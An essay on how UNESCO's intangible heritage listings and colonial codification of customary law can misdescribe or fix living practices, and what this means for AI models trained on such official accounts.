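### A ritual without a recognised place of worship

In 2010 UNESCO listed the semah, a ritual of turning movements to music that Alevis, a large religious minority in Turkey, perform during worship. Alevis usually worship in a cemevi, or gathering house, which Turkish law did not then recognise as a place of worship, although it recognised mosques. In 2016 the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights ruled, in *İzzettin Doğan and Others v. Turkey*, that the state had violated the applicants' freedom of religion and discriminated against them.

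The government could thus promote the semah abroad as heritage while refusing Alevi worship equal status at home. Even a file written with the full cooperation of Alevis would not have removed this contradiction, because a heritage file does not affect a building's legal status. A model trained to treat the semah only as an item of Turkish heritage might describe it to a visitor as a performance. An Alevi might reasonably expect the description to say that the participants are praying.

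### Who is on the lists

These histories concern the relation between a state and its own people. The states themselves also appear on the lists very unevenly. In building GIMMICK, the benchmark based on UNESCO's intangible heritage data, Schneider and colleagues counted the elements and countries in each region. Dividing the first number by the second gives a rough average:

| Region | Elements | Countries | Elements per country |
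|---|---|---|---|
| Asia and the Pacific | 226 | 35 | 6.5 |
| Western Europe and North America | 149 | 23 | 6.5 |
| Eastern Europe | 150 | 25 | 6.0 |
| Arab states | 76 | 18 | 4.2 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 98 | 28 | 3.5 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 73 | 40 | 1.8 |

A country in Western Europe or North America has about three and a half times as many elements as one in sub-Saharan Africa. A developer who samples evenly from the lists will pass this imbalance on to the model. The gap between countries is probably wider than the table shows, because a dataset built from the lists leaves out countries with no listed elements.

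The averages are approximate. The regional country counts add up to 169, but the dataset covers only 144 countries, so some countries seem to appear under more than one region. About 11% of the elements belong to several countries, and a region with many shared elements will have a lower average than one whose countries nominate separately.

Averages also hide differences within a region, where one country may have dozens of entries and another only one. Morgret put China's total at 39 entries in 2018. Without China, the average for Asia and the Pacific would fall from 6.5 to about 5.5.

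The table also doesn't explain the gap. UNESCO may favour some regions, but a government may also have joined the Convention late, may lack the staff to prepare files or may not care about the lists. To separate these causes, researchers would need to know how many files each country submitted and what happened to them. Africa did somewhat better at the most recent session, with 12 of the 60 inscriptions, according to Xinhua, and four African countries received their first inscription.

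Most importantly, the ratio measures how often states appear, so it doesn't show how well their people are represented. The meshrep adds one to Asia's total, as it would if Uyghur villagers had written the nomination file themselves.

### How often the Committee agrees

In 2026, 60 of 64 proposals were inscribed, an acceptance rate of 94%. Three of the 59 nominations for the Representative List failed, as did one of the four for the urgent list.

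Because the rate is so high, a developer can infer little more from an element's listing than that a state wanted it listed and completed the paperwork competently. The rate doesn't prove that the Committee is careless, since governments can withdraw weak files before it examines them.

Political favours could also raise the acceptance rate. One way to look for them would be to compare the Evaluation Body's advice with the Committee's decision on every file, and check whether the Committee overrules that advice more often for its own members or for powerful states. The overall rate isn't enough to detect favours, because a committee that always followed expert advice and one that traded votes could both accept 94% of nominations.

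The session also considered 18 joint nominations by several countries, and all of them appear to have succeeded. 徐 and 许 note that this is twice as many as the year before. Joint nominations should prevent some disputes like the one over *Manas*, but they make it harder to tell whose views the text expresses, because it has to satisfy several governments as well as the communities in each country.

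### Would stricter rules have helped?

A defender of the lists could reply that these cases are from 2010 and that UNESCO now takes participation more seriously. The criteria already required free, prior and informed consent when UNESCO listed the meshrep and the pirekua, but states now seem to have to document more. UNESCO's 2023 review, for example, discusses community participation for every element it covers.

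The 2023 review's draft decision also goes further than the original rule by referring to "free, prior, sustained and informed consent" for documenting a practice and for keeping the information accessible, "including on digital media". "Sustained" implies that a community should be able to withdraw its consent later. This is difficult for AI developers because they can't easily remove what a model has learned from a video, even if an archive takes the video down.

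Stricter documentation requirements would probably have helped the P'urhépecha, whose main obstacle was that the organisers had not asked them. If Mexico had needed convincing evidence from rural singers, officials would have had to visit them, and the singers could have refused or asked for changes.

In Xinjiang it would have achieved much less. China's report on the meshrep already describes surveys, consultations and contributions from bearers, so it does well on paper. But consent is meaningful only if people can safely withhold it, and no form can establish that they can. A reviewer who sees only the files may not be able to tell a frightened village's signatures from a contented one's.

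Complaints could in principle fill the gap. UNESCO told a UK Parliament committee in evidence that its own committee can discuss problems with a listed element based on information from third parties. Harris and Elkun published such information in February 2023. That November, the draft decision on the meshrep thanked China for reporting on time and did not mention the arrests. Scott (2023), in *UNESCO Made Ukraine a Priority, but Xinjiang Fell by the Wayside*, reports that many Uyghur activists and scholars regard the case as a failure by UNESCO. In Mexico, a complaint to a human rights office did at least lead UNESCO to ask the government for a response, according to Particle.news.

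Bearers sometimes have more power than this. The same 2023 review covers the printing of family histories with movable wooden type in south-eastern China. A council of clan elders supervised the spending of safeguarding money, and local communities raised their own funds to order the books. This is again the government's account, and it concerns the years after the listing, not the nomination. Still, the families pay for the books and use them, so they would notice if the printers began to work only for tourists. The contrast with the meshrep is a good reason to judge each entry separately, even within one country.

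### Whose voice the developer receives

A list entry gives the developer a government's description of a practice. The practice's bearers may have written most of that description, corrected a draft, signed a form or only learned of the entry from the news. The published entry looks much the same in each case, so its wording is a poor guide to how much the bearers contributed.

A developer who wants to know who decided on a nomination has to look beyond the list entry. The nomination file may identify who wrote it and who gave consent. Independent ethnography can show what the file left out, and local newspapers may have covered any protests. If bearers could not have objected in public without being punished, the developer should treat the entry as a statement of the government's position. That may still be useful, but the developer should not present it to users as what the community believes.

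Suppose a student in Kashgar asks a chatbot how to revive the meshrep in her neighbourhood. An answer based on UNESCO's summary would describe the tradition as one that "enjoys wide participation" and suggest a courtyard, some musicians and an experienced host. Following that advice could have serious consequences. In 2017 the authorities detained a group in Kashgar that had organised its own gatherings, and 14 of its members went to prison.

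## Does official recognition fix a living practice?

An entry that misdescribed a practice when UNESCO listed it may describe it quite well ten years later, either because somebody corrected the text or because the performers changed what they do to match it. A developer who compares the entry with a recent video would see a good match in both cases.

The fear that recognition freezes traditions is roughly that a ministry's description will pick one version of a practice that varies between villages and from year to year. Money and prestige would then go to the groups whose performances fit the description, and other performers would notice and conform. Eventually the description would look accurate because few other versions had survived.

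Each step needs its own evidence:

| Step | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The description picks one version | Older recordings or fieldwork contain versions missing from the file | The file covers the main versions |
| Money and prestige follow the description | Grants and invitations go mostly to groups that match it | Groups that differ from it do just as well |
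| Performers conform | Performances grow more alike after the listing, and faster than in similar unlisted practices | Variety stays the same or grows |
| The record comes to look accurate | Later performances fit the file better than earlier ones did | The practice moves away from the file |

The comparison with unlisted practices matters a good deal, because television, schooling and emigration can also make performances more alike.

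### Authenticity in UNESCO's rules

Authenticity is the claim that a practice or object is the true or original form of a tradition. Cultural sites must pass a test of authenticity to join the World Heritage List. If authenticity depends on original material, a stone cathedral passes more easily than a wooden temple whose carpenters have replaced rotten beams for centuries.

In November 1994, 45 experts met in Nara, at the invitation of the Japanese government and the local prefecture, to discuss the test of authenticity. They produced ICOMOS's *The Nara Document on Authenticity* (1994). In its preamble, they welcomed the World Heritage Committee's wish to apply the test with "full respect to the social and cultural values of all societies". They widened the test so that a building's use and the craft traditions behind it can count as well as its material.

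The 2003 Convention, which covers living practices, has no such test and describes heritage as "constantly recreated". UNESCO went further in the eighth of its 2015 ethical principles, where it wrote that authenticity and exclusivity "should not constitute concerns and obstacles" in safeguarding. The rules therefore allow a community to change its festival and a neighbouring community to celebrate it differently.

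Chao (2017), in *UNESCO's Ethical Principles for Safeguarding Intangible Cultural Heritage*, traces the principles to a 2012 request from the Committee, which followed a debate about commercialisation and people taking heritage out of its context. Eleven experts met in Valencia in 2015 to discuss what a code of ethics should contain. Chao's word count found "community" in every principle except the eighth, which calls for respect for change but doesn't specify whose changes count when officials and performers disagree. The sixth principle partly fills this gap by giving each community the right to judge the value of its own heritage. UNESCO calls the principles "aspirational", and they include no procedure for dealing with a state that ignores them.

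The idea that a tradition has a true form is fairly recent. The folklorist Regina Bendix, in *In Search of Authenticity* (1997), traces it through German and American scholarship from the eighteenth century, when writers such as Johann Gottfried Herder looked for a people's unspoiled spirit in its folk songs. Anyone who believed in such a spirit had to separate genuine songs from corrupted ones, which made scholars the judges. Bendix suggests asking who needs authenticity and why, which is a good question to ask when a ministry promotes an official version of a dance.

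### The official version in Xinjiang

Fieldwork in Xinjiang and among Uyghur exiles has found something close to the feared sequence in three oral traditions: meshrep gatherings, the muqam (long suites of song, instrumental music and dance) and the dastan (sung tales). The Chinese state defines staged versions of all three as the authentic heritage, from which performers should not deviate. Community elders and practitioners consider these versions fake.

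Both sides argue about authenticity, although UNESCO's principle is that it shouldn't be a concern. The elders object that the shows violate the community's values and remove the traditions from everyday life, where people learn and change them. But this objection doesn't depend on the traditions having one original form.

Performers have learned the official version partly through formal training. In *Meshrep Under the Moon has Morphed into Variety Shows*, Humes quotes an article by Rian Thum and Musapir, who report that the state trains musicians in "official, scripted versions of the meshrep" at the Xinjiang Arts Institute. The state also supports lavish performances in the regional capital and in tourist towns such as Kashgar.

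Thum and Musapir compare these shows with a typical meshrep in the village of Tashmiliq. There, a mock court staffed partly by comedians sentenced guests to show off a talent or play a silly game, and the host might hold an auction for a family in trouble. At the staged version, strangers sit and watch, and the charity and any lyrics that officials consider religious are gone. A researcher who filmed the institute's graduates today would find that the official description fits them well.

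This is good evidence that performers can come to conform to an official version, but not that UNESCO's listing made them do it. The authorities have imprisoned people for holding their own gatherings, which is a much stronger reason to conform than UNESCO's recognition. The effect of recognition alone is easier to see where people can safely ignore the official version.

### Toshidon after the listing

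Shimo-Koshikijima is a Japanese island with about 2,500 residents. On New Year's Eve, men in straw costumes and long-nosed masks go from house to house as Toshidon, fearsome deities who have watched the children all year. They scold each child for bad behaviour, praise the good, and leave a large rice cake. *Imagined UNESCOs* (Foster, 2015) describes what happened after UNESCO added the ritual to the Representative List in 2009.

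The Japanese government wrote the nomination. The islanders' only direct part in it was to sign the form, and they learned that it had succeeded when a newspaper reporter rang the village office. In the passage Foster quotes from the file, the government attributes the ritual to a "simple and innocent faith" in a visiting deity. Islanders put more emphasis on discipline. In most neighbourhoods, parents fill in a form beforehand listing what they want each child scolded or praised for, such as not eating vegetables or being kind to a younger brother. A developer would learn more about the values in Toshidon from the parents' forms than from the passage about faith.

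The ritual quickly gained prestige. The town hall hung banners, about 150 people came to a lecture on it, and the lecturer predicted hundreds of tourists. The city government hired a film crew to record that year's performance in all six neighbourhoods that hold the ritual, and it kept the DVD in its offices.

Many islanders worried that this would freeze the ritual. They told Foster that it had always been informal. People asked a neighbour to dress up in whatever was at hand, and they reinvented the masks and procedures each year. Some feared that the DVD would become the reference for future performances. The DVD covers six versions, which is better than a single description, but it shows all of them on one night.

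So far, the fear that official recognition will stop a practice from changing seems mostly unfounded. One local leader signed the nomination only after officials assured him that UNESCO would have no control over the performance, and he later confirmed that UNESCO had been completely "hands off". He and others feel a burden to keep the ritual alive, but not to perform it in a particular way.

Two neighbourhoods responded differently to the same listing, and each largely stayed on its earlier course. Fumoto, which had long banned photographs, continued to refuse to perform for tourists despite growing pressure. Motomachi had always been more open. After a heated debate, its preservation society began admitting up to twenty observers in 2008, when people already suspected that the listing was coming, but it turned away commercial tours. Both responses fit the argument of Foster's earlier article,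 *The UNESCO Effect*, that the designation becomes part of a long-running local discussion about tradition.

A shortage of children threatens Toshidon more than the listing does. The ritual is for children of about four to eight, and in 2013 the Toshidon of Motomachi had only three households to visit. The performers are also older. Many islanders say junior high school boys and other young men once wore the masks, but most performers are now in their twenties or older.

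Foster's evidence covers only a few years, and a recording may matter more after a generation. Most islanders told him the ritual should end if no children are left. But if it lapsed and young families revived it in 2040, the people who remembered how to improvise might be dead, and the DVD would be the obvious guide.

### A genre younger than the Convention

On 2 December 2026, UNESCO's Committee added singeli, a very fast dance music with rapid Swahili lyrics, to the Representative List. Xinhua's *Tanzania's Singeli music added to UNESCO intangible cultural heritage list* (2026) traces it to working-class neighbourhoods of Dar es Salaam in the mid-2000s, so it is younger than the Convention. The Committee evidently doesn't require a practice to be ancient or unchanged.

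Tanzanian officials may have thought singeli needed a longer history anyway. According to Xinhua's *Au-delà de l'inscription, ce que l'Afrique attend du patrimoine culturel immatériel* (2026), Tanzania presented singeli as a traditional genre born on the coast in the early twentieth century. The two dates might refer to different things, since singeli borrows from older styles such as taarab. But a model that learned only the earlier date would date singeli, a music of electronic beats and street parties, about a hundred years too early.

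The state was promoting a milder singeli well before the inscription. According to Africa Is Country's *Tanzania's national sound?* (2026), officials first disapproved of singeli's vulgar lyrics and sexual dancing. They now put much tamer versions on official stages, and a senior culture official has warned that there are systems to deal with any artist who "steps out of line". In 2024, one musician released a song praising the ruling party. The most experimental singeli rarely reaches Tanzanian radio or clubs.

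Officials prepared the nomination in the same period. The Citizen's *Singeli steps onto the global stage as Unesco recognition looms* reports that more than 120 people took part in a workshop on the nomination in March 2025. Singeli musicians attended, according to IPP Media's *Govt issues guidelines to align music content with Tanzanian traditions*, which also covers new rules on what songs may contain. The musicians were thus included in the process while the government was telling them what Tanzanian music should be like.

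Tanzanian governments did much the same to older dances long before UNESCO had any list of living heritage. In the early 1960s, they briefly banned public performance of the Sindimba, an erotic dance, and they preferred restrained dances as national symbols. So the pressure towards respectability doesn't depend on a heritage list, though a listing may add to it. Tanzania's ambassador to France expects the inscription to bring young musicians jobs and a larger international market, and those rewards could make them conform.

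It is too early to know whether they will. Researchers could record all-night street parties and official concerts over the next five years and compare the tempo, lyrics and dancing. If the concerts became tamer and the parties didn't, recognition would have created a second form of singeli alongside the first. A developer would then need to know which form an entry describes.

Some practices also recover after listing, as the Brazilian element that left the urgent list seems to have done. Comparing it with a similar practice that received no help would show how much the listing contributed.

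### What models could add

When a practice changes, a model trained on its old description doesn't, and the source may not change either. One measure in UNESCO's monitoring framework is whether states have updated their national inventories, "in particular to reflect the current viability of elements included". A state can meet that standard by confirming that people still perform a dance, without describing how the dance has changed. Later reports to UNESCO may contain newer information, but they are separate documents that a developer may not collect.

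Models handle change badly even when evidence is plentiful. In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) compared four recent models with the World Values Survey, which has for decades asked people in many countries about subjects such as religion, authority and tolerance. They asked each model to estimate how people in 40 countries would answer, then placed the estimates and the real answers on the same two-dimensional map of values.

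The models placed countries fairly close to their latest surveyed positions but missed much of the movement. In the ten countries that had moved in a clear direction, the typical model showed between 45% and 68% of the real distance. Six countries had reversed direction at some point, and the models reproduced a reversal in four of 24 chances.

Daryani and colleagues also found that the survey closest to a model's picture of a country was, on average, 4.5 to 7 years older than the latest one. The method probably exaggerates this lag, because there is no later survey for a model to match, so random errors also count as lag. Still, researchers repeat these national surveys every few years, and a model has much less to learn from when a village ritual has only one published description.

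A model may also lose the details that distinguish one version of a practice from another. *Polytropos* (2026) tested this by having models describe photographs of museum objects, then turning the descriptions back into images. The recorded culture was recognised more often from the new images than from the original photographs, but the specific object was almost never recognised. If the same happens with rituals, a model would give a convincing account of a masked Japanese ritual that matched neither Fumoto's version nor Motomachi's. *Polytropos* warns that such descriptions already enter catalogues, search results and the training data of later models.

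None of this affects a tradition unless people learn from the model. Shimo-Koshikijima has no high school, so its teenagers leave for the mainland, and many settle there. A parent who grew up on the island and wants to stage Toshidon in a city flat might well ask a chatbot how to perform it.

There is some evidence that people pick up habits from models, such as word choices, though changing a ritual is a much bigger matter. *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic* (2026) describes research in which words that ChatGPT favours became more common in spontaneous speech after its release. In a related randomised experiment, people who met a word in an AI's messages used it more often later. *Doom Researching* (2026) cites de Rooij and Biskjaer's meta-analysis of 19 studies, which found that AI use makes people's ideas slightly more alike, especially in tasks with tight constraints.

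### The feedback loop

If people learn a tradition from a model and then write about it online, their accounts can end up in the next model's training data. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of loop for beliefs in general. They argue that people and models may reinforce each other's views until a group settles on a false belief that new evidence can hardly shift.

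Their mathematical model has one AI and N − 1 people, who are all trying to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each person makes new observations and also listens to the AI, which learns from everyone's current beliefs. People treat the AI's answer as independent evidence even though it contains their own opinion, so they count that opinion twice. Let λ₁ be the weight that the AI gives to each person's belief and λ₂ the weight that each person gives to the AI's. The group is certain to miss the truth if

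(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

The left-hand side is the factor by which old evidence grows each time it travels from the people to the AI and back. If this factor is above 1, the old evidence grows exponentially and drowns out new observations. With 100 people, weights of only 0.1 each are enough to reach that threshold, because 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. Large groups don't necessarily cross it, since people tend to give less weight to a crowd's opinion than to a friend's.

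Qiu and colleagues then ran a simulation in which a small OpenAI model played 100 people and the authority they consulted. The starting opinions came from Reddit debates on four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations. On every topic, the simulated people converged near one extreme.

This is weak evidence about real people. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, had 391 people in the UK read Reddit comments and report their opinions before and after. Six models then predicted each person's final opinion. The models predicted changes of opinion more often than they occurred, but the predicted changes were smaller. The predictions were tolerably accurate only when the models were given the person's real starting opinion. In a long simulation, each round starts from opinions a model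 produced in the round before, so Pohl and colleagues expect errors to build up.

The real-world test used about 838,000 conversations between ChatGPT models and 167,062 users over a year. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts that users mentioned and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on nearby branches. Diversity was high if two randomly chosen concepts tended to be far apart. The main analysis covered concepts about morality, politics or religion.

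Diversity fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three dates when a new version replaced an old one, although other measures gave a different result for one of those dates. Among the most active users, all six measures pointed to a loss of diversity after updates, but only two of these results were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues write that they "aren't yet certain why there are such drops". The concepts people mention to a chatbot are also indirect evidence of what they believe.

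Newer work has tested parts of the loop. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) examines whether a trait planted in a model grows stronger when the model's output becomes training data. The title suggests that it mostly doesn't, since repeating an idempotent operation has no further effect. That would weaken the case for runaway amplification between models, but it doesn't cover the role people play in the loop. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) notes that the full loop, in which AI makes people's work more alike and that work then trains the next AI, "remains unstudied".

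### How far this applies to heritage

The mathematical model fits heritage only partly. In the model, the unknown quantity never changes, and people can always observe it for themselves but never talk to one another. Residents of Shimo-Koshikijima can watch the ritual every New Year's Eve and can also ask their grandparents about it, so a chatbot's mistake would probably not last long there.

In one respect, heritage could be more vulnerable than the mathematical model implies. If performers started to copy the chatbot's mistaken version, the ritual itself would become more like it. Anyone who then checked the chatbot's answer against a real performance would find that it was right, so new observations would confirm the false belief instead of correcting it, as they normally do.

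Nobody has yet shown that this happened to a tradition. *From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering* (2026), on the language and culture of the Hakka people, likewise treats the research on feedback as evidence of plausible mechanisms, not as proof that AI causes minority languages to decline. The risk is probably greatest for a tradition with few living performers, scattered descendants and only one widely available description.

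Developers can reduce errors from this feedback by tracking where accounts come from. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) tested models trained to recognise when several reports derive from the same original. In each of three rounds, a model received one AI-written report, along with old information repeated by up to three simulated people. The training reduced errors from the feedback by an average of 65% to 91%, depending on the model and the measure. The simulated people were only formulas, but the principle carries over easily to heritage lists. A model should count ten travel blogs that paraphrase UNESCO's entry on Toshidon as a single source.

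Giving dates and variants also helps. A chatbot answering the parent in the city flat could give the date of the account it relies on, and explain that six neighbourhoods each perform the ritual in their own way and that islanders used to make the masks from whatever they had.

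## What happened when states wrote down customary law

Most heritage entries describe performances, crafts and festivals. Evidence that listing a dance can fix it in one form doesn't show what happens when officials write down rules of conduct. The closest precedent for that is the recording of customary law, the rules a community follows by custom rather than legislation. Colonial governments in Africa wrote down such rules on marriage and inheritance. Courts enforced the written versions and were still deciding cases by some of them in the twenty-first century.

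A government that writes down customary law faces much the same choices as a developer who turns a description of a practice into a rule for a model. It has to pick informants, choose between their accounts and decide what to do when people later behave differently from the written version.

### The Natal Code

Natal, on the east coast of what is now South Africa, became a British colony in the 1840s. McClendon's *A Dangerous Doctrine* describes how its government, which had very little money, ruled Africans cheaply through chiefs. Theophilus Shepstone, the official in charge of African affairs, appointed chiefs in places that had never had one. These chiefs applied "native customary law", as did white magistrates advised by African assessors. In 1878 the colony turned this law into a written code, partly to rein in Shepstone, who ran the system rather autocratically. The Natal Code dealt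 mainly with marriage, inheritance and bridewealth, the cattle a groom's family gives to the bride's.

The officials worked with chiefs, elders and Africans employed by the colony to establish what the customs were. These men disagreed about many things, but they all gained from a strict hierarchy. Social change was weakening the authority of chiefs and heads of households, and recording that authority in a code as ancient custom would help to restore it. The resulting law stressed the rights of men and elders and the obedience of women and the young.

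Martin Chanock's *Law, Custom and Social Order* (1985), the classic study of this process further north, examines colonial Malawi and Zambia, where the customary law of the family played a part in conflicts between men and women over the new economy. Colonial policy did not always favor men. McClendon, who draws on Chanock, writes that Europeans at first often tried to "liberate" African women from what they imagined to be tyranny. Officials later turned to the chiefs and male elders, when they saw how far colonial rule had disrupted rural society.

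The historian Terence Ranger made a broader version of the argument in his 1983 essay "The Invention of Tradition in Colonial Africa". He argued that Europeans had mistaken flexible customs for fixed and ancient ones, and that some Africans found the mistake useful. Elders appealed to tradition against the young, men against women, and chiefs against their subjects. Ranger later came to prefer "imagined" to "invented", because "invention" gave the Europeans too much of the credit. On this later view, members of the community supplied much of the content of these traditions, so a developer could consult only genuine elders and still end up with a code like Natal's.

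### The twin's cattle

Historians learned much of what they know about these disputes from court records, which include both the judges' rulings and the testimony they rejected. McClendon collected such records in Natal in 1991 and 1992, and one case from 1929 is unusually clear.

Nyovana Mazibuko worked in Johannesburg for several years and sent money to his twin brother, Kula, to buy cattle. When Nyovana died without an heir, Kula kept the herd of 38 cattle and 18 goats, but their eldest brother, Dhlozi, claimed it.

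Everyone agreed that the eldest brother would normally inherit. Kula argued that custom treated twins as one person, so the property still belonged to the surviving twin. He added that Dhlozi had ordered the family to bury Kula's belongings with the dead man and to give Nyovana's to Kula. The chief decided for Kula, and all the witnesses at the later trial also supported him.

Dhlozi appealed to the Native Commissioner, a white official who heard appeals from the chiefs' courts. Under questioning, Kula said that people had originally killed one of every pair of twins, and the chief confirmed it. The rule that a twin inherits therefore couldn't be very old. The commissioner and the appeal court both ruled for Dhlozi, on the grounds that only a custom dating from "time immemorial" could be law. They took that custom to be primogeniture, under which the eldest inherits.

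Kula wanted the cattle, which is a reason to doubt his account, and one case can't show how often twins inherited from each other in Natal. But the judges accepted that people now followed a different rule for twins, and ruled that the rule was too recent to count as custom.

McClendon connects this preference for primogeniture with the politics of the time. In the late 1920s a radical union had gained tens of thousands of rural members, and officials wanted young men back under the control of chiefs and fathers. A younger brother could buy his own cattle with wages from the city, and primogeniture could pass them to the senior man. The policy served both the officials and Dhlozi. Dhlozi does not seem to have been defending tradition, since he complained that the chief had applied an "old Zulu custom which I am ignorant of myself".

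### From the Code to the Constitutional Court

The twins' case arose two years after South Africa passed the Native Administration Act of 1927, which built on Shepstone's system and became the legal basis of segregation nationwide. Section 23 and its regulations covered Africans who died without a will. The regulations treated some of them as if each "had been a European". For most of the others, "Black law and custom" decided who inherited.

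In practice, magistrates took this to mean male primogeniture. A man's eldest son was his heir. If he had no male descendants, his father inherited, and after him the nearest male relative through the male line. Widows and daughters inherited nothing.

The rule reached the Constitutional Court because of a small plot of land in Khayelitsha, a township in Cape Town. Vuyo Mgolombane, a carpenter, died there in October 2002. He had lived with Nontupheko Bhe, a domestic worker, since 1990, and they had two daughters, born in 1994 and 2001. The family lived in a temporary shelter, and he had used state subsidies to buy the plot and some building materials for a house. A magistrate named his father, who lived in the Eastern Cape, as the sole heir. The father planned to sell the property to pay for the funeral. Ms Bhe went to court on her daughters' behalf, together with the Women's Legal Centre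 Trust.

Deputy Chief Justice Langa wrote the majority judgment in *Nonkululeko Letta Bhe v Magistrate, Khayelitsha* in 2004. He struck down section 23 because it chose the law for an estate by the dead person's skin colour. That alone wouldn't have helped the girls, since unwritten customary law would have applied instead and might have excluded them too. The court therefore had to consider primogeniture itself.

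Langa explained the rule's original purpose. A family owned its property collectively, and the heir took over as its head. He controlled the property but also had to support everyone who had depended on the dead man. By 2002 many families no longer lived this way. An heir could live hundreds of miles away, take the estate and never support anyone, and the relatives he neglected were usually too poor to sue him. Magistrates were enforcing the heir's claim to the property even though the custom's protection for the family had largely stopped working.

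Langa distinguished official customary law, the version in statutes, textbooks and court decisions, from living customary law, the rules people follow now. He called the official version "generally a poor reflection, if not a distortion" of the true law. The country's Law Reform Commission had reported that widows often took over their husbands' land and other assets, especially if they had young children, and that in some places the youngest son might be replacing the eldest as heir. Magistrates still applied the written rule.

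Langa described a "deeply embedded patriarchy" in the system that existed before the British came, but he also quoted the legal scholar Thandabantu Nhlapo, who argues that colonial law made it worse. Before colonial rule, everyone under the head of a household counted as a minor, including unmarried sons. Colonial law made this a permanent legal status for women.

Even so, the court did not replace the official rule with the living one. Langa wrote that people's adaptations were "ad hoc and not uniform", which left no single living rule to adopt. Corruption Watch's *Bhe v Khayelitsha Magistrate* (2022) reports that the majority regretted that developing the customary rule, which would normally be desirable, wasn't feasible here. According to the Constitutional Court of South Africa's record, the judges ordered that the country's general inheritance statute should apply, with special provision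 for men who had several wives. The High Court had already used that statute to name the two girls as the only heirs.

Justice Ngcobo, dissenting in part, would have kept the customary rule and developed it to fit the Constitution. Some scholars think his approach was closer to how people live. Himonga (2017), in *Reflection on Bhe v Magistrate Khayelitsha*, finds major areas of agreement between his judgment and recent field research on inheritance. Van Niekerk predicts that abolishing such a central rule will be a "theoretical exercise" and widen the gap between official and living law. If so, the court replaced one often-ignored official version of the law with another. Still, it is hard to see what else would have secured the girls' home in time, because good fieldwork on living practice takes years and the grandfather was ready to sell.

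Living law has also moved away from precolonial custom. Diala argues that present-day customary laws in Africa don't substantively reflect precolonial ones, because people adapted the older rules to economic, political and religious change. A developer can find out what families do now, but nobody can supply the untouched custom that officials in Natal thought they were recording.

### How to prove that a custom has changed

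Four years after Bhe, the same court had to decide when a new practice becomes law. Quimbee's *Shilubana and Others v. Nwamitwa* gives the background. The chief of the Valoyi, a community in Limpopo province, died in 1968 without a son. His daughter, Tinyiko Shilubana, could not succeed him because she was a woman, so his brother Richard became chief. After South Africa adopted a constitution that guaranteed equality, the community's traditional authorities decided that she should be chief. Richard's son claimed the position under the old rule.

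The son would have won easily by the reasoning in the twins' case, but the Constitutional Court ruled unanimously for Shilubana. The Equal Rights Trust's *South African Constitutional Court Protects Customary Law's Development towards Gender Equality* explains that courts should hear evidence of the community's present practice and must acknowledge a development if one has occurred. Past practice is still useful as evidence of what the rule was, but it can't prevent the community from changing the rule.

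Even when a change in customary law has been proved, the court weighs the value of letting a community develop its own law against legal certainty and the protection of rights. Corruption Watch's *Shilubana v Nwamitwa* (2022) lists among the relevant factors how the change came about and how vulnerable the affected people are. In this case the traditional authorities had made a deliberate decision that moved the law towards equality. The judges didn't think the son's expectation of becoming chief was enough to outweigh that.

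Rautenbach (2019) contrasts this approach, which leaves the community in charge of its own rules, with decisions that merge customary and general law to get a better result for women and younger children. The court's choice probably depended a good deal on the kind of evidence it had. The Valoyi authorities had made a decision that lawyers could put before a judge. When thousands of families let a widow keep the house, there is no formal decision to cite, and Langa found their practices too varied to use.

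The test for present practice may therefore work best for changes made by leaders. Chiefs and royal families can document their decisions, and colonial officials consulted the same kind of people. If the Valoyi authorities had instead taken a right away from women, the court could have refused to recognise the change because of its effect on vulnerable people. Without that safeguard, courts that defer to present practice would often be deferring to whoever holds power.

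### Courts that require old practice

In Canada and Australia, indigenous people have had to prove that a practice is old before a court will protect it. Dorothy Van der Peet, a member of the Stó:lō people of British Columbia, sold ten salmon caught under a licence to fish for food. Prosecutors charged her, and she argued that the constitution protected her right to sell fish.

In *R. v. Van der Peet* (1996), seven of the nine judges of the Supreme Court of Canada upheld Dorothy Van der Peet's conviction for selling salmon. They held that a constitutional Aboriginal right must rest on a practice "integral to the distinctive culture" of the group claiming it and continuous with the group's customs before Europeans arrived. Practices that arose solely in response to European influence don't qualify. The judges accepted that the Stó:lō had exchanged salmon before Europeans arrived, but concluded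 that the exchange had not been a defining feature of Stó:lō society, so it gave her no right to sell the fish.

Critics object that the test produces "frozen rights" because it protects a culture only as it was when Europeans arrived. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Van der Peet Case* notes that the two dissenting judges thought the Stó:lō did have a right to sell fish. Barsh and Henderson, in *The Supreme Court's Van der Peet Trilogy*, complain that the majority made rights harder to prove. Under a unanimous ruling six years earlier, a group had to show only that its ancestors practised an activity and that the government had never properly extinguished the right. After *Van der Peet*, it also had to show that the activity was central to their culture.

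The objection is right about which activities qualify, but it exaggerates how rigid the test is. A gap in the history of a practice doesn't necessarily defeat a claim, and people may carry on an old activity by modern means. In a 2006 case about Maliseet and Mi'kmaq men charged with offences over timber from public land, the Supreme Court of Canada reconsidered the phrase "distinctive culture" and upheld the men's right to harvest wood for domestic uses, including materials for a modern house. The test still doesn't protect a trade that a people developed after contact, however important that trade has become.

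Australia's test was harsher on the people whom settlement had harmed most. In 1994 the Yorta Yorta claimed public land and waters around the Murray River. Their claim was the first of its kind to go to trial under the Native Title Act. The trial judge heard 201 witnesses over 114 days. He found some of the claimants' oral evidence "credible and compelling" but gave it less weight than the writings of Edward Curr, a settler who had occupied land in the area from 1841 to 1851 and published his books more than thirty years later.

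The judge also relied on an 1881 petition in which 42 Aboriginal people asked the governor of New South Wales for land because the government and settlers had taken all of theirs. He treated it as evidence that they no longer followed their traditional laws. Many of them had ties to a mission whose founder, Daniel Matthews, suppressed Aboriginal languages and customs and had almost certainly helped to write the petition.

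The claimants in *Members of the Yorta Yorta Aboriginal Community v Victoria* (2002) lost again in the High Court of Australia. The leading judgment allowed for some adaptation but required people to have observed their laws "substantially uninterrupted" since Britain claimed sovereignty. The reason for an interruption made no difference. If a missionary had stopped people from practising their customs, their descendants could lose their claim, and reviving the customs later would not restore it.

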